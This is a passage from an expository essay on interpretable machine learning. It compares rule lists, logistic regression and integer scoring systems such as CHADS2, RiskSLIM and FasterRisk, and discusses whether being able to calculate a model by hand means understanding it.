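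Claims that a simple model "performs as well" as a complex one often rest on small studies, where a tie is weak evidence. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* followed 78 patients after an operation for bleeding around the brain. Logistic regression scored 0.881 and XGBoost 0.885. The researchers calculated that with so few patients, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, twice the gap between their best and worst models. They warn against treating the result as evidence that the methods are equally good.

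Short rules usually lose something, though not always much. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* tested a set of five rules, with two conditions each on average, for predicting which patients would return to intensive care. The rules were not in any order, so this was not a rule list. These were the results:

| Method | Number of rules | AUC |
|---|---|---|
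| New rule set | 5 | 0.705 |
| CART | 27 | 0.686 |
| CN2 (an older rule program) | 846 | 0.647 |
| C4.5 (an older tree program) | 250 | 0.561 |
| Random forest | – | 0.727 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.752 |

The five rules did better than hundreds of rules from older programs, which supports Rudin's complaint that people judge simple models by the output of outdated software. The five rules still scored 0.047 lower than XGBoost, although the margins of error overlap.

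*EXPLORE* reports a similar loss of predictive performance on Dutch general practice records. The researchers searched exhaustively for rules with at most five inputs and compared them with seven other methods on five prediction tasks. Random forests, XGBoost and a form of regression that drops weak inputs did best on every task, by margins that varied. The researchers also found between 1,381 and 20,320 rule models that were nearly as good as their best one. Thousands of short rules can be equally good and still all be a little worse than a regression, so this finding doesn't contradict the benefit that Rudin predicts from the Rashomon effect. Her argument is about models close to the best of any kind, whereas these were close to the best rule.

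*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Johansson and colleagues tried decision trees and decision lists on 16 tasks from drug research. Combinations of many models were more accurate than a single readable model, but the difference was small.

Outside medicine, simpler models sometimes predict almost as well as complex ones and sometimes far worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven data sets using the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model identifies every class with few false alarms. Logistic regression trailed XGBoost by 0.015 on one data set and by 0.616 on another. Single trees trailed by between 0.015 and 0.190, and they beat logistic regression on five of the seven data sets. The trees may have been too large to follow by hand, but the results show that logistic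 regression can predict badly on data that a series of tests handles well.

Billa and colleagues compared readable models on 79 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome and found no overall winner. A method that adds up curves had a slight lead, while logistic regression and trees with up to six tests per path had mostly overlapping results. The researchers could not reliably predict from a data set's features which method would do best.

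Most of these studies tested trees or unordered rules rather than rule lists, but the difference may not matter much. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compared lists and trees that handle some cases and pass the rest to a complicated model. On 13 data sets, it found no evidence of a difference in accuracy when both handled the same share of cases. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) studied similar combinations, some of them based on CORELS, and notes that accuracy typically falls as the rules handle more of the cases. If so, short rules are good enough for only some of the people in a data set.

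The evidence doesn't show that rule lists generally match the best available model, or that they are generally more accurate than logistic regression. Rule lists do better on some problems and logistic regression on others, largely because they can express different patterns.

### One condition per rule

Every rule list with a single yes-or-no condition per rule is also a linear classifier. Consider this list:

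1. If a, yes.
2. Otherwise, if b, no.
3. Otherwise, if c, yes.
4. Otherwise, no.

Write 1 for a fact that is true and 0 for one that is false. The list then predicts yes exactly when

4a − 2b + c > 0.

If a is true, the total is at least 4 − 2 = 2, so the answer is yes whatever b and c are. If a is false and b is true, the total is at most −2 + 1 = −1, so the answer is no. If only c is true, the total is 1, and if none of the three is true, it is 0.

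The same recipe works for a list of any length. Give the last rule a weight of 1 and double the weight for each rule above it, with a plus sign for yes and a minus sign for no. Each weight is then bigger than all the later ones put together, since 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. The first rule that applies therefore always outvotes the rest, which is just what the order of a rule list means. (If the default is yes, add one half to the total.)

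As a rule list gets longer, the weights soon become too big to use by hand, even if the list itself is easy to read. With twenty rules, doubling makes the top weight 524,288. Smaller weights often work, and the example above could use 2a − b + c > 0 instead. But if the answers alternate between yes and no all the way down a twenty-rule list, and any combination of facts can occur, the smallest possible whole-number weights follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) and still reach 6,765.

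### Counting

Many linear classifiers can't be written as a rule list with one condition per rule. The simplest example is a majority vote, such as a clinic's policy of admitting anyone with at least three of five warning signs. As a points score, this policy needs one point per sign and a threshold of 3.

A rule list can't do this with short conditions. Suppose its first rule tests only two of the signs. When that rule applies, the other three are still unknown. The clinic should admit a patient who has all three and should not admit one who has none, but the rule gives both patients the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them.

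The same reasoning works for a majority of any odd number of items, n. If the first rule tests fewer than (n + 1)/2 items, the untested items form a majority and can decide the vote either way. Some rule must therefore test at least (n + 1)/2 items, for example three out of five or five out of nine.

One list that works for the clinic has a rule for each of the ten possible groups of three signs, such as "if fever, cough and a fast pulse, admit", and sends everyone else home. For nine signs, a list of this kind would need 126 rules with five conditions each, while the points score would only count how many of the nine signs are present. A designer could shorten the list by allowing the condition "at least three of these five signs", but that condition is itself a points score.

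Risk often rises as a patient's problems accumulate, and a rule list handles this badly. On the stroke list, a 62-year-old whose only problem is an earlier mini-stroke gets a risk of 23.8% from line 3. So does an 85-year-old with both an earlier mini-stroke and a blocked carotid artery. Only the first rule that applies counts, so the second patient's age and blocked artery make no difference. More rules could separate the two patients, but the list would grow with every combination that mattered.

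Rule lists have a similar difficulty with gradual change. They have to cut age into ranges, so a person's predicted risk can jump on a birthday and then stay the same for ten years. Logistic regression changes its prediction gradually, but it adds the same amount to the log-odds for each year of age. Rudin says she knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where that would be appropriate. The risk of re-arrest, for example, should fall with age and then level off. A list with two or three age ranges can roughly capture that pattern, but a regression with a single weight for age can't.

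### Interactions

Rule lists are at their best when the effect of one fact depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose that either of two medicines controls a patient's blood pressure, but that they are dangerous together. A treatment is acceptable if it includes exactly one of them:

1. If both medicines, no.
2. Otherwise, if the first medicine, yes.
3. Otherwise, if the second medicine, yes.
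4. Otherwise, no.

No linear classifier can do this with one weight for each medicine. Suppose the weights are u and v, the constant is k, and a positive total means yes. Each medicine alone must give a yes, so u + k and v + k are both positive, and so is their sum, u + v + 2k. Both medicines together must give a no, and so must neither, so u + v + k and k are each zero or less. Their sum is also u + v + 2k, which therefore cannot be positive, a contradiction.

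Letham and colleagues tested their program on a problem made entirely of interactions, predicting whether X had won a game of noughts and crosses from the final board. The data set contained every possible final board. There are eight ways to get three in a row, and no single square decides the game. The program found all eight and made no mistakes on boards it hadn't seen. Even on this problem, logistic regression got 98% right. CART got 90% because it chooses one test at a time, although a tree can express the rule perfectly.

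It is less clear that interactions matter much for strokes. Letham and colleagues suspect that adding up risk factors is the wrong approach, and point to a longer successor to CHADS₂. In the study that matched the successor's scores to risks, the estimated risk was 9.6% for patients with 7 points but only 6.7% for those with 8. Yet their logistic regression also adds up risk factors, and it predicted slightly better than their rule list.

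A designer can give logistic regression an interaction by adding an input for it. For the two medicines, the designer can add a third input, "both", that is 1 only when the patient takes both. Then first + second − 2 × both is positive when the patient takes exactly one medicine and zero otherwise. If the regression gets every condition in a rule list as an input, the doubling weights let it copy the whole list.

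Letham and colleagues cite a related result of their own, that rule lists built from a given set of candidate conditions have the same VC dimension as linear models that use those conditions as inputs. The VC dimension of a family of models is the largest number of cases that the family could label in every possible way, and it limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In theory, then, neither family is more prone than the other to mistaking chance patterns in the training data for real ones.

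In practice, someone has to decide which interactions to add to the regression. Twenty facts form 190 pairs, and a regression with a weight for each pair would be too long to work out by hand. A program that builds a rule list can search the same pairs and keep only the two or three that matter.

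## Can a linear classifier be made simple enough to calculate by hand?

A linear classifier can pass the strict test if its designer turns it into a scoring system, with a few yes-or-no items worth whole numbers of points, and prints the risk for every possible total. Scoring systems are the main alternative to rule lists for a model that needs no calculator, and they work better when several factors each add to the risk.

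### From parole to strokes

Scoring systems are much older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois and gave each prisoner one point for every favourable factor in his record, up to a maximum of 21. The total determined the prisoner's estimated chance of "making good or of failing upon parole", as Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, recount. Doctors have assessed newborn babies with the Apgar score since the 1950s. CHADS₂, the stroke score, dates from 2001:

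| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or "mini-stroke" | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a stroke within a year | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

Each extra point raises the risk by a little under half, whichever item it comes from.

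Researchers disagree about where these points came from. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) says that a panel of experts chose both the items and the points. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) gives CHADS₂ as an example of a score made by rounding logistic regression weights. On either account, nobody searched for the points that would predict best. Rudin and Ustun make the same complaint about many well-known scores in medicine and criminal justice.

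### A points table is a logistic regression

The points table that gave a 22-year-old man with three prior arrests a 73.1% risk of re-arrest is, as his case showed, a small logistic regression. Written out in full, its log-odds, z, are:

z = −1 + (1 if two or more prior arrests) + (1 if five or more) + (1 if any arrest for a local ordinance offence) + (1 if aged 18 to 24) − (1 if aged 40 or over)

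All the weights are 1 or −1, and everything after the constant is the points total. The designer applies the sigmoid function to each possible value of z and prints the results:

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The seizure score 2HELPS2B has the same six percentages in its table, for totals of 1 to 6, although it predicts a different outcome. RiskSLIM, the program that produced both scores, allows only whole numbers for the points and the constant, so every risk is the sigmoid of a whole number. In the seizure score, the log-odds are the total minus 3.

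CHADS₂ has nearly the same form. A logistic regression with log-odds of 0.41 × total − 3.97 matches all seven of its risks to within 0.4 percentage points.

Logistic regression can therefore be made simple enough to do by hand while staying linear. The decimal weights in the invented regression allow so many different totals that nobody could print a risk for each one. The points table replaces age with two yes-or-no questions and the decimals with whole numbers, which leaves only six totals. The designer calculates the exponentials once, with a computer, and prints the risk for each total.

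Splitting age into ranges also lets a points table give 3 points to the youngest group, 1 to the next and none to the rest, a pattern that a single weight for age can't represent.

RiskSLIM's whole-number constant and points leave large gaps between risks, with nothing between 50.0% and 73.1%. Liu and colleagues' program, FasterRisk, fills them in by dividing the total by a number m, called a multiplier, before applying the sigmoid:

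risk = 1/(1 + e^−((total + constant)/m))

One of their scores estimates the chance that a breast lesion is cancerous. It has a constant of −2 and a multiplier of about 3.3, so totals of 2, 3 and 4 mean risks of 50.0%, 57.6% and 64.8%. Dividing by the multiplier adds no work for the doctor, who still adds whole numbers and looks up the risk.

### How much do the weights matter?

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a linear model often predicts nearly as well with equal weights as with the best possible ones. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) cites his result to support scores in which every item is worth one point.

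Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose the best weights for three inputs are 3, 2 and 1, and that the inputs vary equally and independently of one another. The correlation between the best total and a total with equal weights is then

(3 + 2 + 1)/(√3 × √(3² + 2² + 1²)) = 6/6.48 = 0.93.

The two totals would rank most people in a similar order, even though one weight is three times another. The correlation is even higher if the inputs tend to rise and fall together, as many medical risk factors do. But it drops to 0.69 if the best weights are 10, 1 and 1. Equal weights are therefore a poor choice when one item matters far more than the others, and CHADS₂ gives an earlier stroke more weight than its other items.

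The designer also has to choose the right items and a sensible cut-off. *RegScore* (Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues, 2025) tested an equal-weights method on patients with suspected pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). The method replaces each weight in a fitted logistic regression with 1 or −1, depending on its sign. It was right for only 66% of patients on average. About 82% of the patients in the data had the condition, so diagnosing every patient with it would have been more accurate. The method's accuracy also varied greatly between training runs, perhaps because the cut-off was sometimes in the wrong place.

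### Rounding a fitted regression

The easiest way to get points is to fit a logistic regression and round each weight to the nearest whole number:

points = round(weight)

Liu and colleagues give an example of how rounding can go wrong. A regression's weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three items drop out of the score, although together they add 0.85 to the log-odds, slightly more than the third item, which counts for one point.

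The designer can save the small weights by stretching all of them before rounding. If M is the most points that any item may have, then

points = round(M × weight / largest weight),

ignoring minus signs when finding the largest weight. With M = 5, the weights in the example become 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. With M = 3, they become 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0.

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, built this formula into a method called select, regress and round:

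1. Select a few inputs, one at a time, always adding the one that most improves the fit.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those inputs only, with a mild penalty on large weights.
3. Stretch the weights and round them.

The researchers tested the method on 21 public data sets covering subjects such as credit applications and heart disease. Models with at most five inputs, and with each item worth between −3 and 3 points, had an average AUC of 0.87. Logistic regressions that used all the inputs, 20 on average, did about as well, and random forests reached 0.92. Rounding alone lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

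The researchers also made a rule to help judges decide whom to release before trial. It gives defendants 3 points if they are 18 to 20, 2 if they are 21 to 30, 1 if they are 31 to 50, and none if they are older. One missed court date adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The judge releases anyone with 3 points or fewer, so a 40-year-old who has missed one court date is released, while a 25-year-old with the same record has to post bail.

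Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 79% of defendants, compared with the 69% whom judges released without bail, and that 13.0% would miss a court date instead of 13.3%. The rule did almost as well as a random forest with 64 inputs. These figures are partly guesswork, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them, but they changed little when the researchers allowed for moderate differences between released and detained defendants that the records don't show.

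An earlier version of the rule used five inputs, including unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. The researchers cut these to two after talking to prosecutors, partly because some could have harmed poorer defendants. The earlier version had fourteen lines of points, so limiting a rule to five inputs doesn't guarantee a short table.

### Why small errors in the weights do little harm

Jung and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for their results. They treat a simple score as the full regression's score plus random noise. If the full scores follow a bell curve in each group, those with the outcome and those without, and the two curves are equally wide, then

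AUC of simple score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full score)/√(1 + γ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each group. Across the 21 data sets, γ averaged 0.22. At that value, a full model's AUC of 0.90 would fall to about 0.88. With γ at 0.5, it would fall only to 0.85.

The formula covers all the information a simple score leaves out, including the inputs the designer dropped. It doesn't help if the full regression predicts poorly. In one data set, the task is to predict whether White can win a chess endgame with king and rook against king. Every linear model did badly on it, presumably because the answer depends on the pieces' positions relative to one another.

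### Searching for the best whole numbers

Rudin and Ustun object to rounding on principle. In their view, a designer who wants the best whole-number points should search for them directly, because the best decimal weights may lie a long way from the best whole ones. They developed two programs to do this. SLIM is for yes-or-no decisions and looks for the points that minimise

share of cases misclassified + C × number of items,

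where C is a penalty that the designer chooses. This is nearly the same goal that CORELS has for rule lists. RiskSLIM is for estimating risks, and it minimises

average of ln(1 + e^(−yz)) + C × number of items,

where z is the log-odds and y is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the logistic loss, which ordinary logistic regression also minimises. It punishes confident mistakes. If a model gives someone a 73.1% risk, the loss is 0.31 if the outcome happens and 1.31 if it doesn't.

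If each of 20 items can have from −5 to 5 points, there are 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, possible assignments. RiskSLIM avoids checking them all by using branch and bound, as CORELS does. It quickly calculates a lower limit on the loss for each region of possible scores by replacing the curved loss with straight lines that never rise above it. In a test by Ustun and Rudin with 20 inputs and 50,000 artificial cases, it found a good score in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

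As with CORELS, a search that runs to completion proves that no other score within the designer's limits fits the training data better than the one it found. If that score still predicts badly, the limits are too strict.

Direct search also makes it easier to meet special requirements. For the sleep apnoea score, the doctors wanted no more than five items, a false-alarm rate below 20%, and no points in the wrong direction, such as a deduction for high blood pressure. Rudin and Ustun trained 975,000 versions of a penalised regression called elastic net, and only 1% met all three conditions. SLIM builds the conditions into its search. Elastic net needed eight items to detect as many cases as SLIM did with five.

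The main weakness of exact search is speed. Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per model, and on the COMPAS data it failed to finish for any score with more than two items. FasterRisk instead finds a good regression with a few decimal weights and makes variations by swapping one input for another. It then tries about 20 multipliers on each version and rounds the weights one at a time, checking how each choice affects the fit. FasterRisk finished within minutes and had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM, even when RiskSLIM had an hour. Part of the advantage comes from the multipliers, which let FasterRisk search scores that RiskSLIM can't express.

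FasterRisk produces many scores of similar quality, and a doctor can choose among them. Two of its scores for breast lesions had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on new patients. One includes the lesion's oval shape, and the other uses a second age range instead.

### Why the evidence on rounding conflicts

Rudin and Ustun's strongest evidence against rounding comes from the seizure data. They measured calibration error, the gap between the predicted risk and the share of patients who actually have seizures. RiskSLIM's error was 2.5%, compared with 3.7% for plain rounding and 11.5% for stretching and rounding. With both kinds of rounding, patients with a higher score sometimes had fewer seizures than patients with a lower one.

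Jung and colleagues compared their rounded rules with SLIM, limiting both to five yes-or-no items and 3 points per item. Both averaged 86% accuracy. SLIM found a provably best score for only 7 of the 21 data sets in six hours, and even on those 7 it did no better than rounding.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. AUC depends on how a score ranks people, and accuracy depends on who falls on each side of the cut-off, so multiplying all the points and the cut-off by 5 changes neither. Calibration depends on the risks printed under the table, which will be badly wrong if someone rescales the points without adjusting the sigmoid.

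This seems to be what happened in the stretched seizure score. It gives 5 points for each discharge per second in one pattern of brain activity, and its log-odds are the total minus 15. An increase of half a discharge per second therefore adds 2.5 to the log-odds, which raises a 7.6% risk to 50%. With plain rounding, the same increase adds only 0.5, which raises a 37.8% risk to 50%. Dividing the stretched total by a multiplier, as FasterRisk does, would remove most of this exaggeration.

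Jung and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. They skip the sigmoid and find what percentage of people with each total in the training data had the outcome. About 20% of released defendants with 3 points missed a court date, so 3 points means a risk of about 20%. This works only if enough people have each total. With too few, chance alone can make the estimated risk fall as the score rises.

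The two groups also started from different regressions. Rudin and Ustun's rounding methods remove inputs by penalizing large weights. A penalty severe enough to leave only a handful of inputs also shrinks their weights, so the model is already poor before rounding. Jung and colleagues choose the inputs first, so they can use a milder penalty.

Careful rounding is therefore good enough for sorting people into two groups, at least on data like theirs. The case for using it to estimate risk is weaker. The probabilities from Jung and colleagues' five-input rules differed from those of a full regression by about 6 percentage points on average, though some of that gap comes from using fewer inputs. A doctor deciding whether a patient's risk is 4% or 10% would have reason to prefer a score that a program has optimised for calibration.

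### Other goals for the search

Methods from 2026 keep the whole-number points but change what the program tries to achieve. Shiina and colleagues aim at a high AUC directly. Their program looks at every pair of people in which one had the outcome and the other didn't, and gives each pair a penalty:

penalty = max(0, 1 − (score of person with outcome − score of person without))

When scores are whole numbers, a pair in the right order differs by at least 1 point and has no penalty. A tie has a penalty of 1, and a pair in the wrong order has a larger one. The average penalty is therefore at least the share of pairs not in the right order, so reducing it raises a guaranteed minimum for the AUC. On public data sets, the program often had a higher AUC than methods based on penalties or on adding inputs step by step, and it took a few minutes at most.

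Shiina and colleagues also limit the number of questions instead of the number of lines in the table. The re-arrest table has five lines, but a person needs only three facts to calculate the score by hand: the number of prior arrests, whether any was for a local ordinance offence, and the age at release. Looking up a fact usually takes longer than adding a point, so limiting the number of questions is more useful.

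Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, choose points according to how useful the resulting decisions are. Net benefit counts the people a score correctly flags and subtracts a charge for false alarms:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of people

Here t is the risk at which the user would act. A doctor who would treat anyone with a risk of at least 20% is in effect willing to treat four people unnecessarily to help one who needs it, so a false alarm has a quarter (0.2/0.8) of the weight of a true positive. The program maximises net benefit over a range of thresholds, because doctors may not agree on one. In tests on public data sets and a large set of credit records, it achieved high net benefit and was competitive on AUC and calibration.

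### Scores for quantities

Most scoring systems predict whether something will happen, but doctors sometimes need to estimate an amount. They diagnose pulmonary hypertension when the average pressure in the lung artery exceeds a limit, and measuring that pressure requires putting a tube into the artery. Grzeszczyk and colleagues built RegScore, a score that estimates the pressure from a patient's details and measurements from a heart scan.

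A score like this needs no sigmoid or table of risks, because the total is the estimate in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). With five items, RegScore's estimates were off by 8.5 mmHg on average, compared with 7.6 mmHg for a random forest. When the researchers used the estimates to decide who had the condition, RegScore was right for 86.6% of patients, FasterRisk for 85.4% and RiskSLIM for 85.2%.

To get these results, the researchers dropped the requirement for whole-number points. The items are still yes-or-no questions, so a person only has to add decimals. A designer could probably round the points to the nearest mmHg. Rounding five items and a constant can change the total by at most 3 mmHg, and usually by much less, which is small compared with an average error of 8.5 mmHg.

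A version with 50 items reduced the error to about 7.7 mmHg but would be tedious to add up. Another version reduced it to 7.2 mmHg with five items per patient, but a neural network sets each patient's points from the heart scan. A doctor could check the addition but could not work out where the points came from.

### Is a whole-number score simple enough for a hospital ward?

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that whole-number points alone don't make a score usable at the bedside, because doctors work under time pressure and with interruptions, and are more likely to make mistakes when they have to combine +5 with −3. They want every item to be worth exactly one point, so that a doctor only has to count how many apply. A policy of admitting anyone with three of five warning signs has this form, and short rule lists express it badly.

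AgentScore uses language models to write the items of a checklist. An agent based on GPT-5 receives a description of the available data and some summary statistics, but no patient records. It proposes yes-or-no conditions, and ordinary code tests them on the data, discarding those that predict poorly or overlap too much with conditions already in the pool. A second agent rejects conditions that make no medical sense, and a third assembles a short checklist. Code then decides how many items a patient must meet to count as high-risk.

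On eight prediction tasks from hospital records, AgentScore's checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. Ordinary logistic regression reached 0.72 and decision trees 0.73. An older method that also gives one point per item, but chooses from ready-made conditions, reached only 0.62. AgentScore's new conditions therefore probably account for much of its success, and they might also improve a score with unequal points. The testing also matters, since a language model working without it scored 0.59.

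The researchers also asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare AgentScore's checklists with scores from FasterRisk, assuming that both predicted equally well. In 71% of the comparisons, the clinicians thought the checklist would be easier to use at the bedside. The study collected these opinions but didn't test how quickly the clinicians could score patients.

One of the checklists predicts death from cystic fibrosis and rates a patient high-risk if at least two of its four items apply. Two of the items are lung function at or below 50% of the expected value and lung function at or below 30%. A patient at 25% meets both, so severe loss of lung function counts double, as it would with a two-point item. A third item is a fall in lung function of at least 15% from the patient's best result in five years. To check this, a doctor has to find the old result and compare it with the new one,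 which is more work than adding points such as 5 and −3.

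## Does being able to calculate a model amount to understanding it?

Calculating a model and understanding it are different abilities, although the first often helps with the second. A doctor can correctly add up the points on a checklist without knowing why any of its items predicts death. They may also understand which factors most affect the result of a risk equation they can't calculate in their head.

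Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish three properties that researchers often confuse. A model is comprehensible to the extent that people can apply it to new cases without mistakes, which is close to simulatability. It is justifiable if it agrees with what people already know, and plausible if they accept it as a satisfactory explanation. One of their examples is a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't agree with anything people know about the weather.

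### A rule that was easy to follow and dangerous to use

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. One of the programs learned rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described the case with several colleagues in 2015, and it has become a standard example in the field.

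The rule accurately described the records. Pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

Anyone could apply this rule, but applying it repeatedly would not have shown what was wrong with it. To see the problem, a person had to know how hospitals treated these patients, and that information was not in the model.

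Defenders of readable models draw a different lesson from the case: people found the faulty pattern about asthma because one program produced it as a readable rule. The project's most accurate model, a neural network, was trained on the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. The researchers decided not to use it on patients.

This is a good reply, but it is a better argument for being able to read a model than for being able to calculate it. A doctor only had to see "asthma" next to "lower risk" and know some medicine. A logistic regression with a negative weight for asthma would have shown the same problem, even if nobody could work out its probabilities by hand. Readability also helps only with faults that somebody recognises, so a false pattern that sounded sensible would probably have gone unnoticed.

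### Apartment prices with the model shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works make better use of it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

The model was an ordinary linear regression, so it had no sigmoid. Some people had a version with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had an eight-input version that added inputs such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group saw the weights, and the other half saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so almost any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

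In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments from New York's Upper West Side and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group estimated prices without a model.

The last two apartments were unusual one-bedrooms, one with two bathrooms and the other with three. The two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so the two extra bathrooms in the three-bathroom apartment added $700,000, almost as much as all 726 square feet of floor area. Neither version of the model accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both predicted prices that were much too high.

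People who saw the weights of the two-input version were the best at guessing its predictions, as one would expect of a small model. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with people who saw no weights and had only the examples to go by. Showing people an equation too long to use can therefore be worse than showing them no equation.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights strayed from their model's predictions about as far as people using the hidden eight-input version. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. People with a model did better than people without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

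The researchers had expected people who saw the weights to differ in how well they corrected the model's mistakes, but had not predicted in which direction. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not. The later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people who saw the weights correct mistakes less well? |
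|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were ten times lower, closer to the American average | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

One of the two causes Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest is that the weights gave people more numbers to look at, so they overlooked the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the combination removed the difference.

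The other explanation is that people tend to stay close to a number they have just given. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights guessed the model's inflated prediction fairly accurately just before making their own estimates. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, and their own estimates were lower too. If so, being good at simulating the model contributed to people's errors.

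These results are good evidence that people can predict a model well and still judge it badly. But they come from one kind of model and one task, and the participants were members of the public rather than estate agents. Participants gave their guesses on a scale, so many may not have done the calculation. The experiments did not include rule lists, which could give different results.

The weights were still useful to the researchers. They saw that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, worked out where that would make its prices wrong, and used this to design the odd apartments. As in the asthma case, a readable model helped people who were looking for faults, but not people who were pricing apartments.

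### Reading the weights without doing the sum

People often want to know how each input affects a model's predictions in general, rather than what the model predicts for a particular case. In a linear model, they can get much of the answer by reading the weights. Billa and colleagues call linear models transparent because the sign and size of each weight show what an input contributes. In the invented regression about re-arrest, a reader can see at once that prior arrests raise the predicted risk and age lowers it. They don't need to calculate the sigmoid to see this, because it never changes the direction of an effect.

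The size of a weight is harder to interpret than its sign. Age has the smallest weight in that regression, 0.047, compared with 0.21 for each prior arrest. But people's ages can differ by decades, and a difference of twenty years changes the log-odds by 0.94, more than the 0.84 from four arrests. Someone who ranked the inputs by weight alone would put age last, even though it may well matter most. Points tables mostly avoid this problem because each item is a yes-or-no question, so a two-point item always counts twice as much as a one-point item.

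Weights can even help explain a model that nobody could calculate by hand. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a method that uses a short weighted sum to explain a single prediction from any model. In their example, a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that low debt took 3 percentage points off the rate and a short credit history added 11. The customer learns which fact raised their rate and by how much, even if the model is a huge neural network.

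Being able to calculate a model doesn't help readers understand it unless the inputs mean something to them, a requirement Lipton called decomposability. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) makes the same point about decision trees. Even a simple tree's thresholds may mean nothing to its users if the variables were mathematically transformed first.

### The whole reason behind a line in a list

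The condition printed on the line that applies is only part of the reason for a rule list's prediction. The other part is that the condition on every earlier line failed, which is why Lakkaraju and colleagues counted hidden conditions.

The last line of the stroke list from Letham and colleagues is "everyone else: 8.7%". If this line applies to a woman of 80, the full reason for her prediction is that she is over 70 and has none of the five medical conditions in the earlier lines, from paralysis on one side to an altered state of consciousness. So a line with no conditions of its own has a reason with six parts, and changing any one of them could change her predicted risk.

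The list can also stop before it reaches a reason that matters. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an abstract example that works well as a lender's rules:

1. Under 21 and unemployed: refuse.
2. Otherwise, no unpaid debts: accept.
3. Everyone else: refuse.

The lender refuses an unemployed 20-year-old with unpaid debts at line 1, because of his age and lack of a job. His debts alone would also have been enough, since nobody with unpaid debts gets past line 3. If he finds a job and applies again, the lender will still refuse him. He could have calculated his first result correctly without learning this.

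In other cases a line contains conditions that make no difference. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who has either a job and savings or a guarantor and a house. If someone writes this policy as a decision tree and copies the tree into a list, one line may read "job, no savings, guarantor and house: accept". The job and the missing savings don't matter, because the guarantor and the house are enough. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that such surplus conditions also occur in lists that programs learn from real data.

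### How hard is it to find the shortest reason?

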